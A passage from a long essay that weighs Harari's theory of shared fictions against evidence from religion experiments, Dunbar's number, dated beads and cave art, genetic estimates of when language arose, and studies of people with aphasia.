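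Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016) studied both religious belief and behaviour towards strangers in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*. They recruited 591 people from eight communities in Brazil, Fiji, Mauritius, Siberia, Tanzania and Vanuatu. Each player had 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. In one version of the game, the coins in one cup went to the player, and the coins in the other went to a stranger of the same religion in a distant place. Before each roll, the player silently chose a cup. If the die showed one colour, the player was supposed to put a coin in the chosen cup, and if it showed the other colour, in the other cup. Players could easily cheat because nobody else knew which cup they had chosen.

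An honest player would put 15 coins in the stranger's cup on average. Someone who put in only 12 could have been honest, because an honest player would put in 12 or fewer about 18% of the time. But luck mostly averages out over hundreds of players, so the researchers could look for a bias in a whole group without knowing who had cheated. They found that people gave more to the distant strangers if they thought their god knew what people did and punished wrongdoing. This also held when the other cup was for people of the same religion in the player's own community.

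This is some of the best evidence for Harari, since the strangers had little in common with the players except a religion. However, the researchers did not assign people to gods at random, and people who believe in a watchful god may differ in other ways, including how honest they are. The result also suggests that the content of a belief matters, since sharing a god who takes no interest in theft might do little to benefit strangers. Religious fictions can also turn people against outsiders. Harari said in *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for El País (Jiménez Barca, 2026), that some people where he lives believe God will reward them for killing someone of another religion.

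### Did gods come before large societies?

If belief in such gods made large societies possible, it should usually have appeared before those societies grew large. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019), by Whitehouse, François and colleagues, reported the opposite after using Seshat, a database of past societies, to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. Gods who punished people for wronging one another seemed to appear only after a society had become complex, usually once it had more than about a million people.

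Whitehouse and colleagues' conclusion depended on how they had treated missing data. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that about 60% of the entries for moralizing gods were missing, and that the original analysis had counted all the missing entries as evidence that a society had no such gods. Most of the gaps were in earlier and smaller societies. People there may have believed in moralizing gods, but those who could not write left no texts recording the belief. When Beheim and colleagues stopped treating missing entries as absences, the data no longer showed that moralizing gods arose after the rise in complexity. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in 2021.

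Turchin, Whitehouse and the other Seshat researchers then revised their data, but in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2023) they still found no sign that moralizing gods had caused societies to become more complex. Warfare and productive farming were better predictors of complexity, and warfare also helped predict moralizing religion. That counts against the idea that people needed a punishing god before they could form a large society. But the evidence for early beliefs is still poor, and statistical methods can't recover beliefs that people left no record of.

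Harari could accept this result, because he doesn't say that the fictions have to be about punishing gods. An early state might have depended on a divine king or on a story about the founding of the city. This flexibility makes his theory harder to test. Every large society has had laws, a religion or a ruler, and he counts all of these as fictions or as dependent on them. So no society could be a counterexample, and the claim that large-scale cooperation depends on fictions becomes true almost by definition. To test it, researchers would have to pick a particular kind of belief, as Purzycki and colleagues did, and ask whether people who hold it cooperate more than people who don't.

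### The limit of 150

Harari says that sociological research has established the figure of 150, but it originally came from the brains of other primates. In the early 1990s, the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared the typical group sizes of primates with *C*, the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He fitted this equation to predict group size, *N*:

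log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ *C*

The ratio *C* is about 4.1 for humans, which gives a group size of 148. The prediction is sensitive to the measurement because the equation raises *C* to the power of 3.389. If *C* were 10% higher, the predicted group would have about 204 members.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the calculation with newer data and methods in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*. One method gave average group sizes of 69 to 109, depending on the brain measure, with 95% confidence intervals that ran from 4 to 520. The other gave 16 to 42, with intervals from 2 to 336. Because the intervals were so wide, the researchers concluded that specifying any one number was futile. Dunbar defends 150 with counts of actual human groups, such as villages and the people on families' Christmas card lists. Those counts may show that 150 is a common group size, but they don't show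 that groups stop working above it.

Without a firm limit on how many people someone can know, it is harder to say when people would have begun to need fictions. But the basic problem Harari describes remains, because nobody can know everyone in a city of 50,000.

Hunter-gatherers may also have dealt with more people than Harari's comparison with chimpanzees suggests. *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) examined 32 foraging societies and found that most people in a band were not close relatives. Both men and women might move to another band when they married, so many people had siblings or in-laws elsewhere. *Hunter-gatherer inter-band interaction rates* (Hill, Wood and colleagues, 2014) examined contact between bands among the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania. It estimated that a man could see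 more than 300 other men making tools in his lifetime, while a male chimpanzee might interact with only about 20 other males.

A chain of relatives and friends can therefore connect many more people than live in one band. A visitor whose sister has married into the band is not quite a stranger, and her hosts don't need to share a myth with her to trust her. But Hill and colleagues also found that people with a ritual relationship had more contact, which is closer to what Harari has in mind. The Ache and the Hadza have stories and rituals as well as in-laws, so studying them can't show how widely people would have cooperated through ties between in-laws alone.

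### What the reviewers said

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book's sweep made up for its weaknesses. Rosen thought it deserved its success and found its survey of human history rewarding, but considered some claims overwrought, such as that the main aim of modern science is to give people eternal life. The English philosopher Galen Strawson wrote in the Guardian in 2014 that much of the book was extremely interesting, but that carelessness and exaggeration overwhelmed its merits. *Book Review*, a post about *Homo Deus* on the forum LessWrong, questions whether shared fictions deserve so much of the credit for human success. People also copy one another, use tools and solve problems far better than other animals, and the effects of these abilities are hard to separate.

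The harshest of these reviewers, writing in The New Atlantis, called the book "fundamentally unserious". The reviewer objects that Harari treats only the material world as objectively real and yet explains history by the power of ideas. Harari also describes morality as a human invention, but suggests that industrial farming may be the greatest crime in history. The reviewer asks why, on these assumptions, anyone should care what happens to other species.

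Harari can partly answer this objection with his account of consciousness. Unlike a nation, a caged hen can suffer, and her suffering does not depend on anyone believing in it. He can therefore say that her pain is real even though it exists only in her mind. But he still has to explain why we ought to prevent suffering if "ought" is part of a story that people made up.

### Fictions or conventions?

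The reviewer in The New Atlantis also doubts that "fiction" is the right word for things like money and law. The philosopher John Searle had offered a different account in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He distinguished *brute facts*, such as the fact that there is snow on Mount Everest, from *institutional facts*, such as the fact that a piece of paper is a ten-pound note. He thought institutional facts typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper issued by the Bank of England (X) counts as money (Y) in Britain (C).

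A ten-pound note is money only because people accept it as money. Given that they do, it really is worth ten pounds, and someone who thinks it is worth fifty is wrong. People can therefore use money without believing anything false. Millions of people know that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street in the stories, but no such detective ever existed. People who worship a god usually think that the god, unlike money, would exist even if nobody believed in it. If they are wrong, they share a false belief.

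Harari can reply that he uses "fiction" as a technical term. He says scholars also call such things "social constructs" or "imagined realities", and he insists that an imagined reality is not a lie. On this reading, he and Searle agree about how money works and disagree mostly about what to call it. Peugeot is a difficult case for Searle's formula, because no physical object counts as the company. In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle allowed that the law can create a corporation by declaring that it exists, an account very close to Harari's story about Armand Peugeot's lawyer.

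Harari also has a good reason to look beyond conventions. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because other drivers do, and it would be dangerous not to. No similar benefit explains why a Serb would die for someone he has never met. He probably has to believe something about the Serbian nation, perhaps something false. So fictions in the ordinary sense may help to explain crusades and wars, while mutual expectations are enough to explain how strangers cooperate in a supermarket. Evidence that belief in a watchful god makes people more generous therefore does little to explain why they accept banknotes.

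Searle and Harari both held that such institutions depend on language. Nothing about the look or feel of a banknote makes it money, so people need words or other symbols to represent what it counts as. But neither concluded that consciousness also depends on language, and both thought that a dog could feel pain even though it cannot owe anyone money.

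## The archaeological record of symbols and language

If people began to think and speak in a new way about 70,000 years ago, as Harari believes, the things they made should have changed around then too. Stone Age speech left no trace, so archaeologists look for objects that seem to have meant something to their makers, such as beads, engravings and paintings. They call these objects *symbolic*, often only because the objects have no known practical use.

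### One mutation or many small changes?

The American archaeologist Richard Klein has long argued for a sudden change between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, later than Harari dates it. He thinks a genetic mutation reorganised the brain and made full language possible, and that indisputable art and jewellery appeared as a result. Our species had already lived in Africa for well over 100,000 years by then, so the theory would explain why people's behaviour seems to have changed so much later than their skeletons.

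Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, admitted that fossil skulls can't confirm this, because the mutation would have changed the brain's organisation rather than its size. Genes seemed to offer a better test. In 2002, Stanford Magazine's *New Evidence Supports Klein* reported that researchers in Germany had studied the history of FOXP2, a gene connected with language. But American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* recounts that geneticists later found the same variant in Neanderthals as in modern humans. The ancestors of Neanderthals separated from ours at least 400,000 years ago, so if both species inherited the variant, it can't have caused a revolution 50,000 years ago.

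Klein could propose another gene, but finding a suitable mutation would not show that biology changed before culture. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* asks whether genetic changes caused new culture or resulted from it. If people already depended on talking to one another, a mutation that made them better at it could have spread because it was useful.

In 2000, the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that there had been no revolution. They proposed that modern behaviour built up gradually within Africa, beginning 200,000 to 150,000 years ago, according to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, agree that there was no revolution but do not think the growth was steady. They reviewed the African evidence region by region and found no point at which people acquired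 a complete "modernity package". Innovations appeared at different times in different places, and some lasted much longer than others. For example, *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene* reports that people at Mieso, in Ethiopia, kept making an older style of stone tool for about 60,000 years after others in eastern Africa had adopted a newer one.

Scerri and Will attribute this patchiness largely to population size and how much contact people had with one another. That seems more plausible than a single mutation, because a group can lose a craft more easily than a useful gene. A craft can disappear when the last person who knows it dies. Klein's best reply is that the early objects are too rare or doubtful to count as evidence.

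### Pigments, beads and engravings

*Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) reviews many of the relevant finds. The table combines some dates from that review with dates from other studies.

| Find | Approximate age in years | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Carved mussel shell, Java | 540,000–440,000 | A single object, from a site of *Homo erectus* |
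| Ochre, Kenya | 295,000 | It may have had a practical use |
| Pierced shell beads, North Africa | At least 142,000 | Klein wants carefully shaped beads |
| Engraved ochre, Blombos Cave, South Africa | 100,000–75,000 | Nobody knows what the patterns meant |
| Hand stencil, Muna Island, Indonesia | At least 67,800 | The maker's species is not certain |
| Hand stencil, Maltravieso, Spain | At least 66,700 | Specialists dispute the date and the maker |
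| Pig with human-like figures, Sulawesi, Indonesia | At least 51,200 | The story, if there was one, is lost |
| Ivory "lion-man", Germany | 32,000–30,000 | None about whether it is art |

Ochre, a natural earth pigment, is the weakest evidence of symbolism. People may have painted their bodies with it, but it also works as glue, insect repellent and camouflage. It is harder to find a practical purpose for engraving a pattern on it. *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5 Lithic Industries at Blombos Cave* lists geometrically engraved pieces from layers about 78,000 to 71,000 years old, along with shell beads and bone tools. Other incised pieces from the cave may be up to 100,000 years old.

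Archaeologists date many such layers by optically stimulated luminescence, which estimates how long ago sunlight last reached grains of sand. Buried grains store energy from natural radiation and release it as light when a laboratory shines light on them. The age is the total dose divided by the dose per year. A grain that had absorbed 150 units at 2 units per thousand years would have been in the dark for 75,000 years. The yearly dose is hard to estimate because it depends on the surrounding soil and how wet it has been.

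One set of luminescence dates suggested that the two most inventive periods of the South African Stone Age each lasted less than 10,000 years, which looks like a creative revolution. According to *Neandertal Demise*, newer dates from the Diepkloof rock shelter would make both periods much longer, and about as slow to change as the Neanderthal industries that archaeologists used to contrast with them.

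Beads are better evidence than ochre, since it is hard to think of a practical reason to hang a shell on a string. They are also a problem for Harari, because the comic-book version of *Sapiens* places the first reliable jewellery after 70,000 years ago, and the oldest pierced shells from North Africa are about twice that age. *On holes and strings* dates the beads from Skhul Cave in Israel to between 135,000 and 100,000 years ago. Moroccan and South African beads are "remarkably similar", according to *90,000 year-old specialised bone technology in the Aterian Middle Stone Age*, although the sites are at opposite ends of the continent. The similarity might reflect a shared tradition, or just that people in both places liked the same kind of shell.

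### Hand stencils in Spain and Indonesia

In January 2026, a team co-led by Griffith University announced the oldest reliably dated cave art so far, a faint hand stencil in Liang Metanduno cave on Muna, an island off Sulawesi. Someone had probably sprayed pigment over a hand pressed to the wall. The team could not date the pigment directly, so they dated the mineral crust that formed on top of it.

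Archaeology's *Mark of the Human* (2026) explains the method. The crust contains a little uranium, which turns into thorium at a steady rate. Water carries uranium into a new crust but hardly any thorium, so the proportion of thorium shows how old the crust is. In the simplest case, after *t* years the thorium has reached this fraction of the level at which it eventually settles:

1 − 2^(−*t*/75,600)

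The number 75,600 is the half-life of thorium-230 in years. For a crust 67,800 years old, the fraction is about 46%. The painting must be older than the crust, but this method can't be used to tell how much older. If water later washes some of the uranium out, the crust will seem older than it is.

The previous record-holder was a stencil at Maltravieso in Spain. *Exploring the utility of Geometric Morphometrics to analyse prehistoric hand stencils* gives its age as 70,080 years, with a margin of error of 3,370 years on the younger side, so its minimum age is about 66,700 years. News reports described the stencil on Muna as 1,100 years older. That difference is well within the margin of error, and both figures are only minimum ages, so nobody knows which stencil is older.

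If the Spanish date is right, the artist was almost certainly a Neanderthal, because there is no good evidence of our species in Spain that early. The team that dated the art inferred that Neanderthals and modern humans had inherited the capacity for symbolism from a common ancestor. They suggested as a working hypothesis that language might be more than half a million years old (quoted in Peaceful Science's *When Did We Become Human?*). Other specialists still dispute the art's age and who made it. A stencil is also weak evidence for language, because a child can discover by accident that a muddy hand leaves a mark.

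The hand on Muna is more unusual because someone seems to have narrowed the fingers afterwards, so that they look like claws. Adam Brumm, one of the leaders of the study, took this as a sign of imagination and abstract thinking that is largely missing from the Neanderthal stencils. The archaeologist Paul Pettitt told the Guardian that this was "rather over-interpreting the hand stencil" and that Neanderthals modified theirs too, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can You See the Faded Outline of a Hand?* The change may also have been accidental. The retouching is the main reason for thinking that the artist was *Homo sapiens*, so it would be circular to cite the stencil as proof that only our species did such things.

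*In painted caves, ancient human DNA clings to the walls* (Riddle, 2026) describes the first recovery of ancient human DNA from cave walls. The technique could eventually help connect paintings with their makers. The evidence would be most convincing if the DNA came from inside the pigment, since people who touched the wall later could also have left DNA on its surface.

The earliest known picture that seems to tell a story is also from Sulawesi. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* describes human-like figures interacting with a pig. The crust over the painting is 53,500 years old, give or take 2,300. The same study re-dated a nearby hunting scene and found it to be at least 4,000 years older than archaeologists had thought. Minimum ages can rise like this whenever someone samples an older bit of crust, so the date of the oldest known art is a poor guide to when people started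 making art.

### Dating language from family trees

Genetics offers a way to date language without relying on beads or paintings. Miyagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Every human population today has language, and all languages are built in similar ways.
2. The first split among living populations separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else.
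3. That split happened about 135,000 years ago.
4. If the capacity for language had arisen after the split, some populations would now lack it or have something very different.
5. Therefore, people had the capacity by about 135,000 years ago.

For the third step, Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies. Nine used whole genomes and gave a median of 136,000 years. The three that used the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, gave 138,000, and the three that used DNA inherited only from mothers gave 110,000. The team settled on 135,000, plus or minus 20,000. Individual estimates varied much more widely, and the lowest was 53,000 years. If that were correct, the argument would allow a date almost as late as Klein's.

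The fourth step is weaker than the third. Something that everyone has today need not come from a common ancestor. People on every inhabited continent smoke tobacco, but the habit spread from the Americas in the last few centuries. A gene can also spread between separated groups if it is useful enough and their members sometimes have children together. Miyagawa and colleagues would need to show that the groups had too little contact for such spread after 135,000 years ago, and a date for the first split does not show that. Miyagawa also told MIT News that "all languages are related", but linguists can't trace family resemblances between languages anywhere near that far back.

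Still, the argument makes a very late mutation less likely. People had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago, and perhaps by 65,000. If a mutation in Africa made language possible 50,000 years ago, it would have had to spread to them after they crossed the sea.

Even if every step is right, the conclusion is only about the capacity for language, which people may have had before they used it, just as people 10,000 years ago had brains capable of learning to read before writing existed. Miyagawa and colleagues accept that they can't tell when people began to talk, but they suggest that language triggered the spread of symbolic behaviour, which they think became routine around 100,000 years ago. It isn't clear why the effect would take 35,000 years to appear. The gap is also not much larger than the uncertainty in the date of the split, and it exists only if we set aside older beads and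 ochre as isolated cases.

### What an earlier date means for Jaynes

Jaynes thought that language was no more than 50,000 years old. Dates like this were often based on European art. According to *The Emergence of Language, Symbolism, and Music* (2003), the linguist Merritt Ruhlen suggested that languages began to diversify 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, partly because the apparent explosion of symbols in Europe began then. Since his date is partly based on that art, it isn't independent evidence that art and language appeared together.

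Most of Jaynes's theory could survive a much earlier date for the origin of language. Language would still come before consciousness, as his theory requires. His claim that people built mind-space out of metaphors and his date for the breakdown of the bicameral mind do not depend on when people began to speak. But he would have to accept that people may have talked for 130,000 years, rather than 47,000, without learning to introspect. He can again answer that they had no need to while voices made their decisions, though that answer would have to account for a much longer delay.

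The family tree raises another difficulty for Jaynes. If people on every branch can introspect, the reasoning Miyagawa and colleagues apply to language would imply that the capacity for introspection is also at least 135,000 years old. Jaynes could accept this, because he thinks people had the brains for introspection long before they learned the skill. But he then has to explain how it reached everyone in about 3,000 years, including peoples in Australia whose ancestors had left Asia long before the first cities. They might have invented it separately, as people in several parts of the world invented farming, but many peoples never took up farming. If introspection had spread in the same way, we would expect travellers and anthropologists to have met some peoples who lacked it.

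### What living hunter-gatherers would leave behind

Arguments for a late revolution depend heavily on what archaeologists have not found at older sites. Stibbard-Hawkes tested this reasoning on three groups of African hunter-gatherers, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana. All three have complex languages, myths, rituals and music, so their capacity for symbolic thought is not in doubt. He used lists of nearly everything these groups made, mostly recorded by ethnographers in the twentieth century.

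He recorded what each of 256 objects was made of and whether any part would normally last. Stone, bone and metal would, while wood, leather and plant fibre would not. He also counted an object as symbolic if it was decorative, musical, a toy or otherwise not purely practical. Leaving out materials such as iron and plastic, which the groups got by trade and Stone Age people did not have, he estimated these chances that an object would contain a lasting part:

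| People | Objects listed | Any object | Symbolic object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 90 | 17% | 13% |
| Mbuti | 97 | 8% | 6% |
| G//ana | 69 | 24% | 34% |

Only seven kinds of symbolic object made without traded parts would leave archaeological traces, and five of them involved beads. Hadza children make dolls of unfired clay, which crumble, and the Mbuti decorate bark cloth, which rots. The only lasting Mbuti object recorded is a ritual trumpet, sometimes made from elephant tusk but often from wood. The Hadza used to make beads from twigs and acacia pods, and the Mbuti make them from seeds. An archaeologist who required lasting art as proof of a modern mind would probably conclude that the Mbuti did not have modern minds.

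The study covers which kinds of objects people made, but not how many of each. A group that made thousands of eggshell beads would probably leave a few even if most disappeared. Klein could therefore argue that hundreds of sites without symbolic objects are strong evidence, even though one such site is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance of finding a symbolic object at the camp of people who thought as we do, and no chance at other camps. A single camp without one multiplies the odds that its people thought as we do by 0.9. Twenty such camps multiply the odds by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. This calculation assumes that the camps are independent. If everyone in the region made their beads from seeds that rotted away, twenty empty camps are little more evidence than one.

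In *Hominin cognition*, a reply to 21 commentaries, Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) says that most of them supported or extended his conclusions, but that a few defended reasoning from absence or questioned his suggestion that we should assume early people had modern minds until someone shows otherwise. The critics of that assumption have a point. His results show that missing beads are weak evidence of a simpler mind, but they do not show that people who left no beads thought as we do, or that nothing changed. Robert Kelly and colleagues argued in 2023 that symbolic objects increased too rapidly after 45,000 years ago for differences in preservation to explain the change. They may be right, but larger populations that met more often could have produced the same increase without any change in the brain.

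### Nadia's horses

Surviving art can also mislead. Humphrey (1998), in *Cave art, autism, and the evolution of the human mind*, compared the paintings at Chauvet and other European caves with drawings by Nadia, an autistic girl born in Nottingham in 1967. At six, she had about ten single words and rarely used them. Yet since she was three she had drawn horses in perspective and in motion, mostly from memory and far better than other children. Lorna Selfe, the psychologist who studied her, found that she could match a picture of an object to its silhouette but could not match an armchair with a deck chair as the same kind of object.

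Humphrey points out that Nadia's drawings resemble the cave paintings in odd details as well as in skill. Both often have one animal drawn directly over another. Nadia once drew a giraffe with a donkey's head, perhaps because she lost track of what she was drawing, and Chauvet has a figure with a bison's head and a man's legs. Brumm suggests that part-human figures on Sulawesi express a belief that people and animals were closely connected. They may well, but Nadia's giraffe shows that someone can draw a hybrid without having a belief about hybrids.

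Humphrey's more modest conclusion from this is that cave painting does not prove that the painters had minds like ours, because Nadia could draw in much the same way with hardly any language. One child is enough to show this, at least for the ability to draw realistically. Her case is weaker evidence about cave painting as a whole, since other people gave her pens and paper, while the painters at Chauvet had to prepare pigment and carry light into a cave.

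Humphrey boldly concludes that the painters drew animals so well *because* they had no names for them. Selfe had suggested that Nadia could draw exactly what she saw because words did not interfere, and Nadia lost some of her skill after intensive teaching gave her a little more language. Humphrey proposes that until about 20,000 years ago, people may have used language only to talk about one another. If so, he reasons, they should have drawn people less realistically than animals. At Lascaux, a lifelike bison does stand beside a human stick figure.

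This fits his prediction, but a custom or taboo about depicting people would explain it too. The date is much harder to defend. By 20,000 years ago, people had lived in Australia for at least 30,000 years, and their descendants have names for animals too. On his dating, they and the Europeans would have had to start naming animals separately, after their ancestors had parted. Language also doesn't prevent realistic drawing, since Renaissance painters learned it through long training. Humphrey expects many people to find his conclusion "outlandish" and accepts that the comparisons are not a solid deductive argument, but he thinks the case looks "surprisingly strong".

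### Symbols and experience

The beads and engravings can show that people were probably using symbols by a certain date, but not when they started. If a string of shells marked someone as married or as a member of a group, it worked much as money does in Searle's account, and its wearers needed some way to agree on what it counted as. Such use would be good evidence of abstract concepts and perhaps of language. But people may have worn shells just because they were pretty. Stibbard-Hawkes cites researchers who doubt that ornaments reveal much about grammar, partly because children's understanding of symbols and of grammar do not develop at the same pace.

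None of this evidence can show when experience began. A creature that used no symbols would leave no beads whether or not it felt pain, so a lack of beads, like a newborn's inability to speak, is not evidence either way. Someone who already believed that experience requires symbols could treat the date of the first beads as the latest possible date for the first pain, but the beads wouldn't support that belief. Nadia clearly saw the horses she remembered so well, although she could hardly name anything.

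Introspection is almost as hard to date from objects. The person who narrowed the fingers of the hand stencil on Muna may or may not have reflected on why they did it, and the stencil would look the same either way.

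## Adults who have lost language, never had it or lack inner speech

Brain damage sometimes leaves people much like the man imagined in the first section, who lost his language but still planned his week. Researchers can test these people, unlike the painters of Chauvet, and their cases are good evidence about the constitutive version of the prerequisite claim, on which some kind of consciousness partly consists in thinking in language. Their cases can't test the developmental version, because they had talked for decades before they fell ill. Testing that version requires adults who never learned a language, and researchers have found very few.

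### Sums without sentences

In 2005, the speech scientist Rosemary Varley and her colleagues reported tests of three men with severe aphasia. The men could not use grammar to work out who did what, so they confused sentences like "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man". Yet they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters, such as 12 − 5 and 5 − 12, and sums with brackets. Varley and Michael Siegal had reported in 2000 that one of the three, known as S.A., could judge when another person would be wrong about what was in a container.

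Other patients show similar abilities. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reports that people with severe aphasia have solved problems in formal logic, worked out causes, found their way around and understood what someone else believed. Sheila Hale wrote in the London Review of Books that her husband John could plan a journey, play chess and get around a strange city. He could add and subtract but not multiply, and she thought this was because people learn multiplication tables as words.

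One person who can do a task without language is enough to show that adults don't need language for it. A patient's failure is less informative, because the brain's language areas lie close to areas used for other kinds of thinking, and a stroke often damages both.

But it is hard to be sure that a patient has no language left. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that the best-known patients had mainly lost grammar and could still match words to pictures well above chance. The patients who reasoned badly were those who could neither do this nor produce meaningful speech. The objection fits S.A. and P.R., another of Varley's three men. In tests reported in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, both men did well at matching words with pictures and with synonyms. Neither could name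 a single picture aloud, but S.A. could write 24 of 60 names, while P.R. could write only 2.

People with one form of dementia have roughly the opposite problem. They gradually lose the meanings of words but can still speak in grammatical sentences. The systematic review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* covers twelve studies of this condition, and in several of them people could still calculate fairly well. So some people can do arithmetic with very little grammar, and others after losing many word meanings. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the patients they cite had trouble with both grammar and words, but that doesn't mean those patients had no words left.

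Patients may also still talk to themselves. In the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants said they often did. One man reported seeing the words in his head, as if on a teleprompter, instead of hearing them.

Jaynes thinks that people calculate and judge without consciousness, so even a patient who did sums with no language at all would not refute him. Most of these tests measure reasoning, so they provide evidence about access consciousness. Very few require patients to think about their own minds.

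### Quiet language areas

Researchers can avoid the problem of damage to neighbouring areas by scanning healthy people. They first find a person's *language network*, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, by comparing her brain activity when she reads sentences and when she reads made-up words. Then they give her a task without words and measure activity in the same areas. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the network shows little activity while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

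A brain area may be active during a task without being needed for it, though a quiet one probably isn't contributing much. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that when people in a scanner judged whether drawings showed plausible events, their language networks responded, though less than to sentences. But S.A. and P.R., whose injuries had destroyed much of that network, judged the drawings almost as well as healthy people. Perhaps people who can describe a picture to themselves tend to do so, whether or not it helps.

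The same explanation may apply to more recent evidence on the other side. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, scanned native signers of Japanese Sign Language while they solved picture puzzles and watched signed stories. They argue that linguistic factors are critically involved in conscious thinking. But a signer may put a puzzle into signs without needing to, so activity common to both tasks would not show that solving the puzzle requires language. Interfering with a brain area is a more direct test of whether people need it. Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, used magnetic pulses to do this, and their results also separate language from deductive reasoning.

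In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts, which people use mainly to communicate with themselves. The argument comes from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art. Language may create some thoughts, but S.A. did not seem to lack any that he needed to work out a sum with brackets.

### Sorting by one feature

Abstract concepts may depend more on language than arithmetic does. In 2013, Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman showed sets of 20 pictures to 12 people with aphasia and 12 people without it, and asked them to pick out everything that belonged to a category. The members of some categories, such as farm animals, had a lot in common, while the members of others, such as things that are green, shared only one or two features. The people with aphasia had particular trouble with the second kind, especially those who were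 worst at naming things. Lupyan and Mirman suggested that language helps people focus on one feature and ignore the rest.

People can recognise green by looking, so it is not an abstract concept. But a person who can't isolate a feature might also struggle with sameness.

*The language network is not engaged in object categorization* reports further tests of this idea. Only some people with severe naming problems were especially bad at sorting by a single feature. In healthy people, the language network showed little activity during either kind of sorting, but a network that responds to many kinds of demanding tasks was active. The patients who did badly may therefore have had damage to that network too.

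Peter Langland-Hassan and his colleagues (2021) gave people picture-matching problems that they could not solve just by noticing which things look alike or usually go together. People with aphasia were slower and less accurate than other people, and they took longer on more abstract problems. Those who spoke less well also took longer to report their confidence in their answers, a simple kind of metacognition. These results suggest that language helps with abstract thought and perhaps with judging one's own thoughts. They don't show that either is impossible without language, because people with aphasia could still answer, though more slowly.

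*Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review, describes similar results from Juliana Baldo and her colleagues, who gave stroke patients puzzles with a missing piece. Patients with aphasia struggled most when they had to work out how the parts were related rather than match a pattern by eye. As with the sorting tests, one stroke could have harmed both language and reasoning. But such shared damage can't explain why some people with aphasia reason well, so the dispute is about how much language those people still have.

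### Losing language for a few hours

Most people with severe aphasia can't say what it is like, but someone whose language comes back can. Lecours and Joanette (1980), in *Linguistic and other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia*, describe a 50-year-old man they call Brother John, who answered readers' letters for his religious order's magazine. He had epilepsy, and 12 to 15 times a year a seizure took away much of his language for one to eleven hours. He stayed awake and alert, but at the worst point he could hardly speak and could not tell French, his own language, from a foreign one.

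One of these seizures peaked as his train from Italy to Switzerland reached a small town he had never visited. He collected his suitcases, showed his ticket and found a hotel, although he could not read the signs. The clerk turned him away. At a second hotel he showed his medical bracelet and handed over his passport, pointing to the page with the details the receptionist needed. Later, in the restaurant, he pointed to a line on the menu, guessing from its position that it was neither a starter nor a dessert. The dish was fish, which he disliked, so he ate the vegetables, went back to his room and slept until he could talk again.

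The doctors weren't there, so this story depends on his memory. But they had often examined him over five years, including during seizures, when he could work a tape recorder and carry out instructions they had given him weeks before. About three hours into one seizure, when his language had begun to return, he got 11 of 12 written sums right.

Brother John said he lost his inner speech to the same extent as his speech aloud: "I could not tell you more than I could tell myself." During one seizure he knew someone should tell the janitor he was leaving, but he had trouble finding the words even in his head.

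Some of what he did looks like introspection. He kept a small radio within reach and turned it on to find out how much he could understand, so he was checking the state of his own mind. Once, when he had to answer the telephone, he shouted "Allo!" louder and louder so the caller would think the line was bad. He sometimes wept because he was cut off from other people, even though he knew his language would come back. Among adults who have lost language, his case is the best evidence against the constitutive claim about introspective consciousness.

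His case is still an imperfect counterexample. For part of each seizure he could recite long prayers, and he said he could sometimes repeat a word to himself, so he may have had some inner speech when he reached for the radio. Lecours and Joanette also doubt that he could have closed his eyes and reflected on a treatise by Thomas Aquinas. His case does not count against Jaynes, because he had learned to talk as a child.

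Another patient, who was philosophically inclined, had a stroke in 1980 and lost language within seconds. The patient's own account, *Aphasia: the worm's eye view of a philosophic patient*, gives "the continuance of concept" a central place in a patient's life. This agrees with Brother John's case, although someone who has read a lot of philosophy may be more likely to describe an illness in terms of concepts.

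In 1996, when she was 37, the American neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor had a haemorrhage in the left hemisphere of her brain. In *My Stroke of Insight*, she recalls that her inner voice fell silent, that she could no longer feel where her body ended and that the worries of her past dropped away. The psychologist Alain Morin argued in 2009 that her case supports the view that people need inner speech to be aware of themselves.

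But the haemorrhage also paralysed her right arm, and it may have directly disturbed her sense of her body. Brother John lost most of his inner speech and still knew who he was, where he was going and what he disliked eating, so the loss of inner speech alone probably does not explain what she went through. Even during the haemorrhage, she thought of calling her office and managed it by comparing the shapes of the digits on a business card with those on the telephone. She published her account about ten years later, after a long recovery.

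### Ildefonso and Helen Keller

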